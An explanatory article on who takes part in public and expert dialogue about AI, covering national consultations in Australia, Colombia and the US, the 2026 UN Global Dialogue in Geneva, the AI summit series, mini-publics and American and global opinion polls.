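# Public and expert dialogue about AI: who takes part, why it stalls and whether it changes anything

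## What the dialogue about AI is and how it can stall

The dialogue about artificial intelligence (AI) is the public and expert discussion of how the technology affects people, what it might do later and who should make decisions about it. Governments hold consultations and summits, companies run forums, and researchers argue in papers and in public. Ordinary citizens take part through polls, comment forms and, occasionally, assemblies of people chosen by lot.

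### The questions under discussion

Ethical questions concern fairness, consent, work and accountability, and they often arise after a system has treated someone badly. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government unlawfully used algorithmic tools to decide who had been overpaid welfare and to reclaim the money. Vulnerable people suffered most. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, suspect that the scandal made Australians more willing to comment when their government asked for views on AI in 2023.

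Existential questions concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The route people discuss most is loss of control, in which future autonomous systems escape human oversight. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the British upper house, calls its likelihood uncertain. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

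Then there is the question of who should decide. In the United States it has become a fight between Washington and the states. Branch and Beller (2026), in *Expert Predictions on What’s at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, recount how Republicans in Congress tried three times to block state AI laws, and how President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to sue states over laws it considered burdensome. (Both work for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants such laws.)

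One dispute can belong to more than one of these kinds. Companies train AI models on data that people handed over for other purposes, which is an ethical problem of consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that randomly selected panels give or refuse consent on everybody's behalf, which makes the dispute also about who decides.

For decades, the dialogue about AI was mostly among specialists. Computer scientists discussed loss of control from the early days of their field, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The subject reached a mass audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google so he could speak about the dangers, and researchers and executives signed widely reported open letters. *The Next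 Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites polls in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. In the midterm elections that November, 56% of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

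### Where people talk, and what organisers promise them

In a public consultation, an authority publishes a document and invites comments from anyone, though most people never respond. Australia's government received 510 submissions to its 2023 consultation. The signatories of an open letter write the text themselves and address it to whoever they think should act. Summits bring ministers and company heads together for a day or two, usually to negotiate a declaration. Patel and Wilson (2025) complained in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 had hardly any room for the public. The United Nations has since added its own Global Dialogue. In an expert debate, specialists who disagree explain their reasons to each other, sometimes over months. In a company-run forum, users or members of the public say how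 a product should behave, but the company chooses the question and makes the decision.

Two further settings use a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble a population and deliberate on its behalf. *Public participation in crisis policymaking* reports that such groups generally have between 15 and 100 members, though some have had 500. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes one of the settings, the deliberative poll, in which organisers question a random sample, send the members balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The members talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. They do not have to reach agreement. The other setting, the citizens' assembly, meets over several days and writes recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards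 for democracy* reported that in November 2026 about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democratic life, with AI among their topics.

Mini-publics are meant to add deliberation, in which people get balanced information, hear reasons from several sides and then form a judgment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes deliberation from debate, where people try to win, from bargaining, where they trade concessions, and from "opinion giving", where nobody has to learn or listen first. It uses "dialogue" narrowly, for talk aimed at mutual understanding rather than a decision. By these standards, most of what people call the AI dialogue is debate or opinion giving.

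Organisers also differ in how much influence they offer participants. The International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a body of practitioners, launched the usual scale for this in 1998. The IAP2 (2018) version has five steps, each with a promise attached.

| Step | What the organiser does | What the organiser promises |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives people balanced information about the problem and the options | To keep them informed |
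| Consult | Collects feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the feedback affected the decision |
| Involve | Works with the public from start to finish | To build people's concerns into the options and report what difference they made |
| Collaborate | Treats the public as a partner, including in drawing up options and choosing one | To follow the public's advice as far as possible |
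| Empower | Leaves the final decision to the public | To carry out what the public decides |

IAP2 regards every level as legitimate, depending on the aims, time and resources available. The right-hand column matters more than a level's position on the scale. Even an ordinary consultation carries a duty to report back, which is easy to overlook. The Landscape Partnership points out in its guide to the spectrum that the scale has no level for organisers who break their promise, and Aaronson and Moreno had to add two steps, "acknowledge" and "responsive", before they could use it to grade governments. IAP2 is also revising the scale. According to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a consultant's account from inside the discussions, a working group proposed in July 2026 that "inform" should stop counting as participation, since a leaflet gives nobody influence over a decision.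 IAP2 had not yet approved the change when she wrote.

### Four ways to stall

People may avoid the subject. In a March 2026 poll of 2,000 US adults, 54% said they were getting tired of hearing about AI (Scripps News, *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI*). This is weak evidence on its own, because someone can be tired of chatbot advertisements and still want to discuss the risks. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, gives more direct evidence. It found that a majority of Americans were concerned about AI's long-term effects, but only half had thought about them with any frequency. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that one reason may be that people tend to push away thoughts of death.

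Dialogue can also stall because people talk without understanding or persuading each other. Sometimes they have different things in mind. When Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Numbers also get garbled. Coxon had spoken of the end of the decade and Hubinger of a chance above 10% within ten years. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) apparently combined the two into a chance above 10% by the next World Cup. Some participants respond to the other side's motives instead of its reasons. According to Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, only two opinions were getting through by September 2026: that AI may well kill us all, and that anyone who says so is doing marketing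 for the AI companies. A speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, attributed the fear of extinction to the status anxiety of prominent men. That may be true, but it gives the other side no argument to answer.

In the third kind of stall, nobody with power answers. Colombia's science ministry opened a consultation on its AI roadmap on 29 January 2024, closed it on 6 February and published the final text on 12 February. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final text kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. The ministry told them that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. The team could have done this for 73 responses in six days, but respondents cannot check whether it did.

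Finally, events can overtake the talk. In 2023 the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums on AI, where technology executives were prominent. Hickok and Rotenberg note that the report that followed mentions data centers once. Three years after the forums, 76% of midterm voters opposed a new data center in their community. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had objected to the closed doors from the start, also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills, while Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

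### What counts as a result

A dialogue that does not stall may have an effect at any of three levels. First, it may change participants' views. *A foot in the door?*, a paper on a real mini-public, cites a research review which suggests that taking part often increases people's knowledge and political engagement, at least in the short term.

Dialogue about AI may change a company's product or policy. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a scheme, so far only a proposal, to bring this about. One hundred randomly chosen citizens would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and only companies that adopted one of them could win federal contracts.

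Dialogue about AI may also change public law and policy. After its 2023 consultation, Australia set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, and officials explained how the comments had led to it. The group ran until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno still refused to call Australia, Colombia or the United States "responsive" because, they argued, none of the three had really changed its policies. That seems harsh on Australia, which at least published a response linking particular concerns to particular measures.

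Lawmakers can also act without any dialogue beforehand. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that three US senators were working on an AI safety bill within days of Coxon's resignation, and that his warning was a main motive. So when something changes after a dialogue, the dialogue may have had little to do with it, and the people who took part may already have differed from those who didn't.

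The second problem is self-selection, the distortion that arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400, or 40%, worry about AI. When the council asks for comments, one in ten of the worried adults writes in, as does one in fifty of the other 600. The council receives 40 letters from worried adults and 12 from the rest. Worried adults therefore wrote 77% of the letters, and a councillor who reads them all carefully will still overestimate how many adults in the town worry about AI.

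So the council draws 200 residents by lot instead. Half of them deliberate for a weekend. The other half form a control group of similar people who answer the same questions without taking part, which shows how opinion would have changed anyway. Among those who deliberate, worry rises from 40% to 55%. But newspapers are covering a chatbot scandal during those weeks, and worry in the control group also rises, from 40% to 50%. Deliberation accounts for only 5 of the 15 points, and with 100 people in each group, even those 5 could be due to chance.

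People who take part in dialogue about AI have often chosen to do so, which can make them unrepresentative of the public. The polling company YouGov says that the people who chose to talk to its AI interviewer about AI do not represent the nation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the danger rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard talk on existential risk, where the audience had also chosen to come. Lotteries reduce this problem but do not remove it. In the procedure the OECD describes, the authority invites a large number of people at random, some of them volunteer, and a second draw among the volunteers matches the group to the population. People who find politics tedious can still decline the invitation, and matching the group by age or region does not correct for their absence.

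### What each kind of evidence can show

Records of consultations and summits show who spoke and what the authority published afterwards. They do not cover people who stayed silent, and they rarely show why officials made their decisions. Surveys with good samples include those silent people, but they record what people say before hearing any arguments, and a rise in a survey result from one year to the next does not show what caused it.

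Randomly assigning people to read different messages can show what effect each message causes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group. However, a reaction to a short text is limited evidence of a person's settled opinion, and even weaker evidence of how they will vote.

Long debates between experts can uncover a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. They cannot establish who is right about the future, and the participants are few and unusual. The Irish Times cites a group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% probability that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions) and other experts gave a 0.38% probability that AI will cause human extinction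 by the end of this century. Part of that gap arises because the questions specified different dates and numbers of deaths. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably nearer the truth, but that the spread mainly shows that nobody knows.

Deliberative polls with a control group give the best evidence that discussion itself changes minds. Without a control group, even a large shift is hard to attribute to the discussion. Stanford University reports that support in a South Korean sample for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, but gives no comparison figure. A change of mind among participants also doesn't mean that the wider public will follow or that a minister will act. The subject of the discussion matters too. In *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops*, Lee (2026) concluded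 that two South Korean workshops on health insurance had produced too little useful information for policy, and that technical questions can be too difficult for a mini-public.

Case reports can follow a recommendation from the meeting room to a law or a product, which polls cannot do, but their weakness is the choice of cases. The largest collection, in Chwalisz's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, contains 289 deliberative processes, but it includes only those where the authorities had agreed beforehand to respond to the recommendations or act on them. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how often authorities respond to a citizens' panel without such an agreement. Histories of earlier technologies have the advantage of known outcomes, sometimes decades later. Whether AI is similar enough to any of those technologies is a matter of judgment, and the pace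 is an obvious difference.

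## Records of official consultations and summits

Aaronson and Moreno collected the calls for comments, the public's replies and whatever officials published afterwards from government consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They chose these three countries partly because each had published the comments it received, whereas Canada, for instance, withholds them for privacy reasons. The sample therefore leans towards fairly open governments, and others may well do worse.

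### Three calls for comment

Australia's industry department asked for comments on a discussion paper on responsible AI, and Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. In a narrower consultation, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked about AI models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

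For each consultation, Aaronson and Moreno asked how and when the government approached its citizens, what material it gave them beforehand, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who replied, and whether the government offered evidence that it had used the replies.

Colombians had the least chance to prepare. The ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry posted its social media notice five days before the consultation closed. Americans had five weeks, but NTIA's notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Australians had two months, a discussion paper and links to earlier consultations, though the material was written for readers who already knew something about AI governance.

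Australia also held twelve live events: three roundtables with ministers, an online town hall and eight further roundtables. Together they drew 549 attendances, more than the number of written submissions. The department released no details of the participants, so Aaronson and Moreno could not check who had attended.

None of the three governments advertised much. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, announced the US consultation at Washington think tanks, whose audiences already follow policy professionally. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, or about one for every 50,000 Australians, every million Americans and every 700,000 Colombians. Aaronson and Moreno stress that fewer than 1% of people responded in each country, but who responded matters more than how many did. One percent is also an odd benchmark, since in the United States it would mean more than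 three million submissions.

| Respondents | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms (in Colombia, the private sector) | 106 | 30 | 18 |
| Universities, research institutes and think tanks | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Charities and other non-profits | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Business associations | 30 | 9 | not counted separately |
| Government bodies and staff | 5 | 0 | 8 |
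| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The Australian column covers only the 447 submissions that the department published; the rest were confidential. The Colombian column is also not quite comparable with the others, because the ministry used a form designed for individuals, with questions about ethnicity, disability and sex, and the categories mostly record where people worked. A Colombian professor therefore counts under universities, while an American professor who wrote in her own name probably counts as an individual. Colombia still heard from specialists, as almost 80% of its respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation.

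Individuals, meaning people who did not sign for an organisation, sent 74% of the American comments, but they probably did not represent the general public. A third of them gave no name, though some of these mentioned a job, such as artist or systems engineer. The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that NTIA mostly reached people with a stake in the dispute between open and closed models.

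### What officials did with the replies

Australia did the most. In January 2024, five months after the consultation closed, the government published an interim response that set out what people had said and what it planned to do. Officials responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual, among others. Besides appointing the temporary expert group, they promised to look into a permanent advisory body, which many respondents had wanted.

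In the United States, Davidson said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that NTIA had "listened to concerns", without saying what they were. According to the dates in the study, the comment period still had six days left. NTIA's final report in July mentioned the consultation but did not show how the comments affected its conclusions. Colombia's ministry wrote that citizens had improved its roadmap but did not mark any changes.

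Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in all three countries left commenters with no way to find out what difference they had made. The documents support this well for Colombia and the United States. The study's subtitle also claims that policymakers are not really listening, which is harder to establish. Readers can compare Colombia's published draft with the final text, but NTIA had published only questions, so its public record would look the same whether the comments changed officials' minds completely or not at all.

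The OECD found that on average only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. Aaronson and Moreno believe that unanswered comments add to this kind of distrust. They recommend wider advertising, regular online town halls, outreach to people without reliable internet access, and a published account of how officials responded. They also suggest that officials use AI to summarise large numbers of comments. That would save reading time, but it would not provide the response to comments that was missing in Colombia and the United States.

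### The UN asks the world

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was an attempt to consult on a much larger scale. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it.

The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance consulted online for six months beforehand, by region and by theme, and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society groups sent more than any other kind of respondent. This is a far wider spread than AI meetings usually attract, although more than three quarters of the world's people live on those two continents.

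According to IT-Online, a news site that carried the UN's announcement, governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means help with the computing power, skills and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Over 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

The governments' choice is easy to understand. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and everyone else shares the remaining 10%. Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Internet Had a North Star* that much of the world worries less about existential risks from the most advanced models than about being excluded from the next technological revolution. But the split may be smaller than it sounds. The UN's announcement ranked the priorities without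 giving the margins, so safety could have been a close second for governments. The civil society respondents were also self-selected, as in the national consultations.

The computing figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN set up alongside the Dialogue. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel published a preliminary report the week before the Geneva meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise its main warnings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The amount of software work that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear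 it may be too late.

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. This is sensible if someone else then makes the recommendations. Aneja and Gupta complain that the panel and the Dialogue rarely identified which companies or governments were responsible for the harms they described.

### How many people came

Published attendance figures for the two days in Geneva range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. Tammsaar gave the lowest figure on 8 July and spoke of over 100 countries, according to the *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that promotes human rights in the technology industry. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000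 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives the same number of people from nearly 170 states.

Two larger figures measure something other than attendance at the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues write that the UN convened all 193 member states, but 193 is the number of states entitled to attend. eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports 12,000 participants, but they attended a whole week of events, of which the Dialogue filled two days.

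The most reliable figure is 163 countries, because it also appears on the UN's own page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At least 30 member states therefore sent no delegation. For attendance, the best available figure is "more than 3,000", which CADE took from the co-chairs' summary, written two months later. Tammsaar's 2,200 was probably an early count. The 4,200 may be the number of registrations, but that is a guess.

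Even an exact count of participants would be a poor measure of influence. The United Nations listed Luxembourg's prime minister among its featured attendees, while the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, but each country adds one to the total. A campaigner who travelled to Geneva and never got to speak counts the same as a minister who addressed the hall. A head count also doesn't show whom the participants spoke for, whether anyone changed position after hearing them, or who stayed home because they could not get a visa.

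### Complaints about access and results, and the organisers' reply

In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. Much of the Dialogue in Geneva was close to that. Five civil society coalitions wrote afterwards, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), that they had few chances to talk directly to governments and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice. They asked for help with visas, confirmation for everyone placed on the speakers' list, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people who could not take the floor to contribute. At a meeting the day after the Dialogue, participants described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

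Komaitis made the more basic objection that the UN consulted companies, programmers and campaigners as guests but left the decisions to governments, which don't build the technology and, in many cases, aren't the first to notice its harms. Some leading AI developers did not attend, according to a campaigner he quotes. Another UN initiative, the new AI for Good Global Commission, met the same week. It includes heads of state, UN officials and executives of firms such as Nvidia and Amazon, but nobody from civil society, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

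The co-chairs responded at the meeting on 8 July. Tammsaar acknowledged the criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and said the organisers had found money for people who could not otherwise travel. López agreed that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing. She partly blamed language barriers, said the regional meetings had worked better for this reason, and urged the groups to organise themselves for next time. The co-chairs and their critics largely agree about access. But language does not explain why people who had reached Geneva struggled to get a speaking slot, which the organisers can fix.

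They disagree more about results. In April, López said the process aimed at tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. After the session, Tammsaar called the platform itself the main achievement and hoped the second Dialogue would be more practical. Aneja and Gupta reply that researchers and affected communities documented most of these harms years ago, and that the problem was not a lack of places to discuss them. They also point out that the UN has no authority to turn the talk into enforceable commitments.

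Some of this criticism is unfair to the organisers. The General Assembly asked for a forum where governments and others could compare experience and discuss cooperation, and López and Tammsaar had no power to write rules. But López herself set tangible outcomes as the standard, and the Geneva document does not meet it.

That document is an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs published on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw emerging agreement:

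- AI has great promise, provided that people weigh the opportunities against the risks and that countries gain capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
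- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work together.

Delegations are unlikely to object to any of these four areas, none of which obliges anyone to do anything. The areas include no prohibitions, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had named "red lines", uses of AI that governments should prohibit outright, as one of his four priorities in Geneva. The civil society coalitions wanted the summary to list examples of red lines, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring.

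Even the agreement on human rights looks weak when compared with the national statements. The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The omissions suggest that the co-chairs recorded what nobody contradicted, though a government can leave a phrase out of a short speech without opposing it. The recurring theme in the statements was access to the technology, which governments had also prioritised in writing.

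The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. In the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij expects the session to work towards common understandings on priority areas. He also writes that opening the UN process to every country makes it legitimate but tends to pull it towards the lowest common denominator.

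### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The UN came late to AI diplomacy. Britain held the first of a separate series of summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. At France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

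The summits' titles went from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and their subject widened from the dangers of a few advanced systems to include investment, access and development. The wider agenda gives more countries a reason to attend but leaves less time for the dangers that prompted the first summit.

Elonnai Hickok, who manages the Global Network Initiative, told Komaitis that the summits and the UN Dialogue have produced few lasting mechanisms for collective action. She is largely right, though one exception is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley and that Bengio also chairs. When the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held a closed discussion in July 2026, participants thought that this report and the UN panel's had brought the forums closer to a common list of risks, including job losses, biological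 threats and the loss of personal autonomy. Such a list helps people discuss the same risks, but it does not limit what anyone may build.

Work from one meeting also carries over into others. A network of civil society and academic groups held discussions at the Indian summit and turned them into submissions to the UN Dialogue, and the Swiss hosts say they want to connect existing communities rather than create new ones. These links are useful, but each extra meeting is a burden on small organisations. Some told the Global Network Initiative that the number of competing events made it hard to follow the important conversations.

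### Washington and Beijing

Any international limit on advanced AI would mean little without the United States and China. Accounts of the American role in Geneva differ. Aneja and Gupta write that the country was absent, and then that it decided to remain outside or peripheral. Tanner and colleagues record that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The United States therefore took part, but only at working level.

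China sent its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide. According to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, he wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He also said countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, a remark presumably aimed at Washington.

Both countries are also building their own groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings discussion were unimpressed by either. Several wondered what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan, and speakers described the Chinese organisation, which has no Western members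 and few African ones, as mostly for show. Some feared that the two groups together would push other countries to choose a side.

The rivalry limits agreement. Komaitis argues that each government sees AI mainly as a source of economic and military advantage, so it avoids promises that might restrict it. A forum that wants both governments to take part therefore has a reason to avoid the subjects most likely to divide them. He writes that in Geneva, military uses, mass surveillance, job losses and corporate monopolies got much less attention than general discussion of safety and inclusion. As a result, governments and companies settle those subjects elsewhere, with fewer people watching.

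But the rivalry between the United States and China explains only part of the trouble. Both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, and neither blocked the resolution that created the UN Dialogue, so they can agree when agreement requires little of them. Nor did countries in Geneva split over human rights according to whether they were closer to Washington or Beijing. Japan, an American ally, left the subject out of its statement, as did the Group of 77 and China. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that finding agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible", which would be true of many subjects besides AI.

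The Brookings participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in the autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific. They had modest examples in mind, such as how to respond when a freely downloadable model causes an incident, or how to report risks that AI poses to the financial system.

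## Surveys of the public

A good survey picks people at random, so it also reaches those who would never write to a ministry during a consultation. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American polls that used random selection. Quinnipiac University rang randomly generated phone numbers, and the other four pollsters used standing panels whose members had been invited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls that used panels anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew Research Center put the question to its randomly recruited panel.

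### More worry than enthusiasm

In all five polls, more Americans took a negative view of AI than a positive one. Four of the polls show that the size of the gap depends heavily on the answers people could choose from. The Annenberg figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and from an earlier round than the one Roser used.

| Pollster and date (2026) | Adults | Question | Favourable | Both equally | Unfavourable |
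|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Annenberg, February–March | 1,330 | What impact will AI have on the United States over ten years? | 17% | 32% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Will AI do more good or more harm? | 34% | – | 55% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 42% | – | 57% |

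When a survey offers no middle answer, 42% of respondents say AI is good for society. When Pew lets people say they are equally excited and concerned, 37% do, and only 9% say they are more excited than concerned. From Pew's results, a campaigner could truthfully report that fewer than one in ten Americans are more excited than concerned about AI, and an AI company that almost half are at least as excited as concerned.

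Answers about the pace of AI development vary less. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar majority in February, 63%, but only 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The majority who say "too fast" therefore looks solid, but some of the people who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right may have been unsure. In 2023, 49% said "too fast", according to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, though that figure comes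 from a different pollster.

Opinion on AI is also becoming more partisan. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said this. President Trump opposes a slowdown and has called the warnings a "hoax", which may have influenced his supporters. But YouGov uses a panel that anyone can join, so the two polls are not strictly comparable. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) gives better evidence because it tracks one question over time. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Majorities in both parties still want strict regulation.

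Elsewhere opinion is more evenly divided. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found nearly as many people excited about AI as nervous, and often the same people felt both. Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, while nervousness was more common in Europe and North America. Britain is one of the more anxious countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products make 62% of Britons nervous, against an average of 50%, and excite 29%.

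Some of the evidence for Asian optimism about AI is weaker than it looks, because people can expect AI to change their lives and still dread the change. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in a Stanford University institute's yearly review of AI, describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic and notes that over 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years.

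The polling company Gallup calls its own version of the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many ways besides AI use, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid. Within the United States, Annenberg found that 46% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 34% of heavy users.

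### Who follows the subject, and who talks about it

Almost all American adults have heard of AI, but how much they have heard varies by gender, age and education. In Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022, and only 3% had heard nothing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of men had heard a lot, compared with 41% of women, and 61% of adults under 30, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of people with a postgraduate degree had heard a lot, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less.

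These results are self-reported. The Rutgers researchers found a gap between how much Americans know about AI and how much they think they know, so part of the difference between men and women could be a difference in confidence.

Hearing more about AI is not consistently linked to either optimism or pessimism. Of the people who had heard a lot, 39% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were also more often positive (20% against 13%) and half as likely to be unsure. Young adults have heard the most and are the most pessimistic age group, but women have heard less than men and are also more pessimistic.

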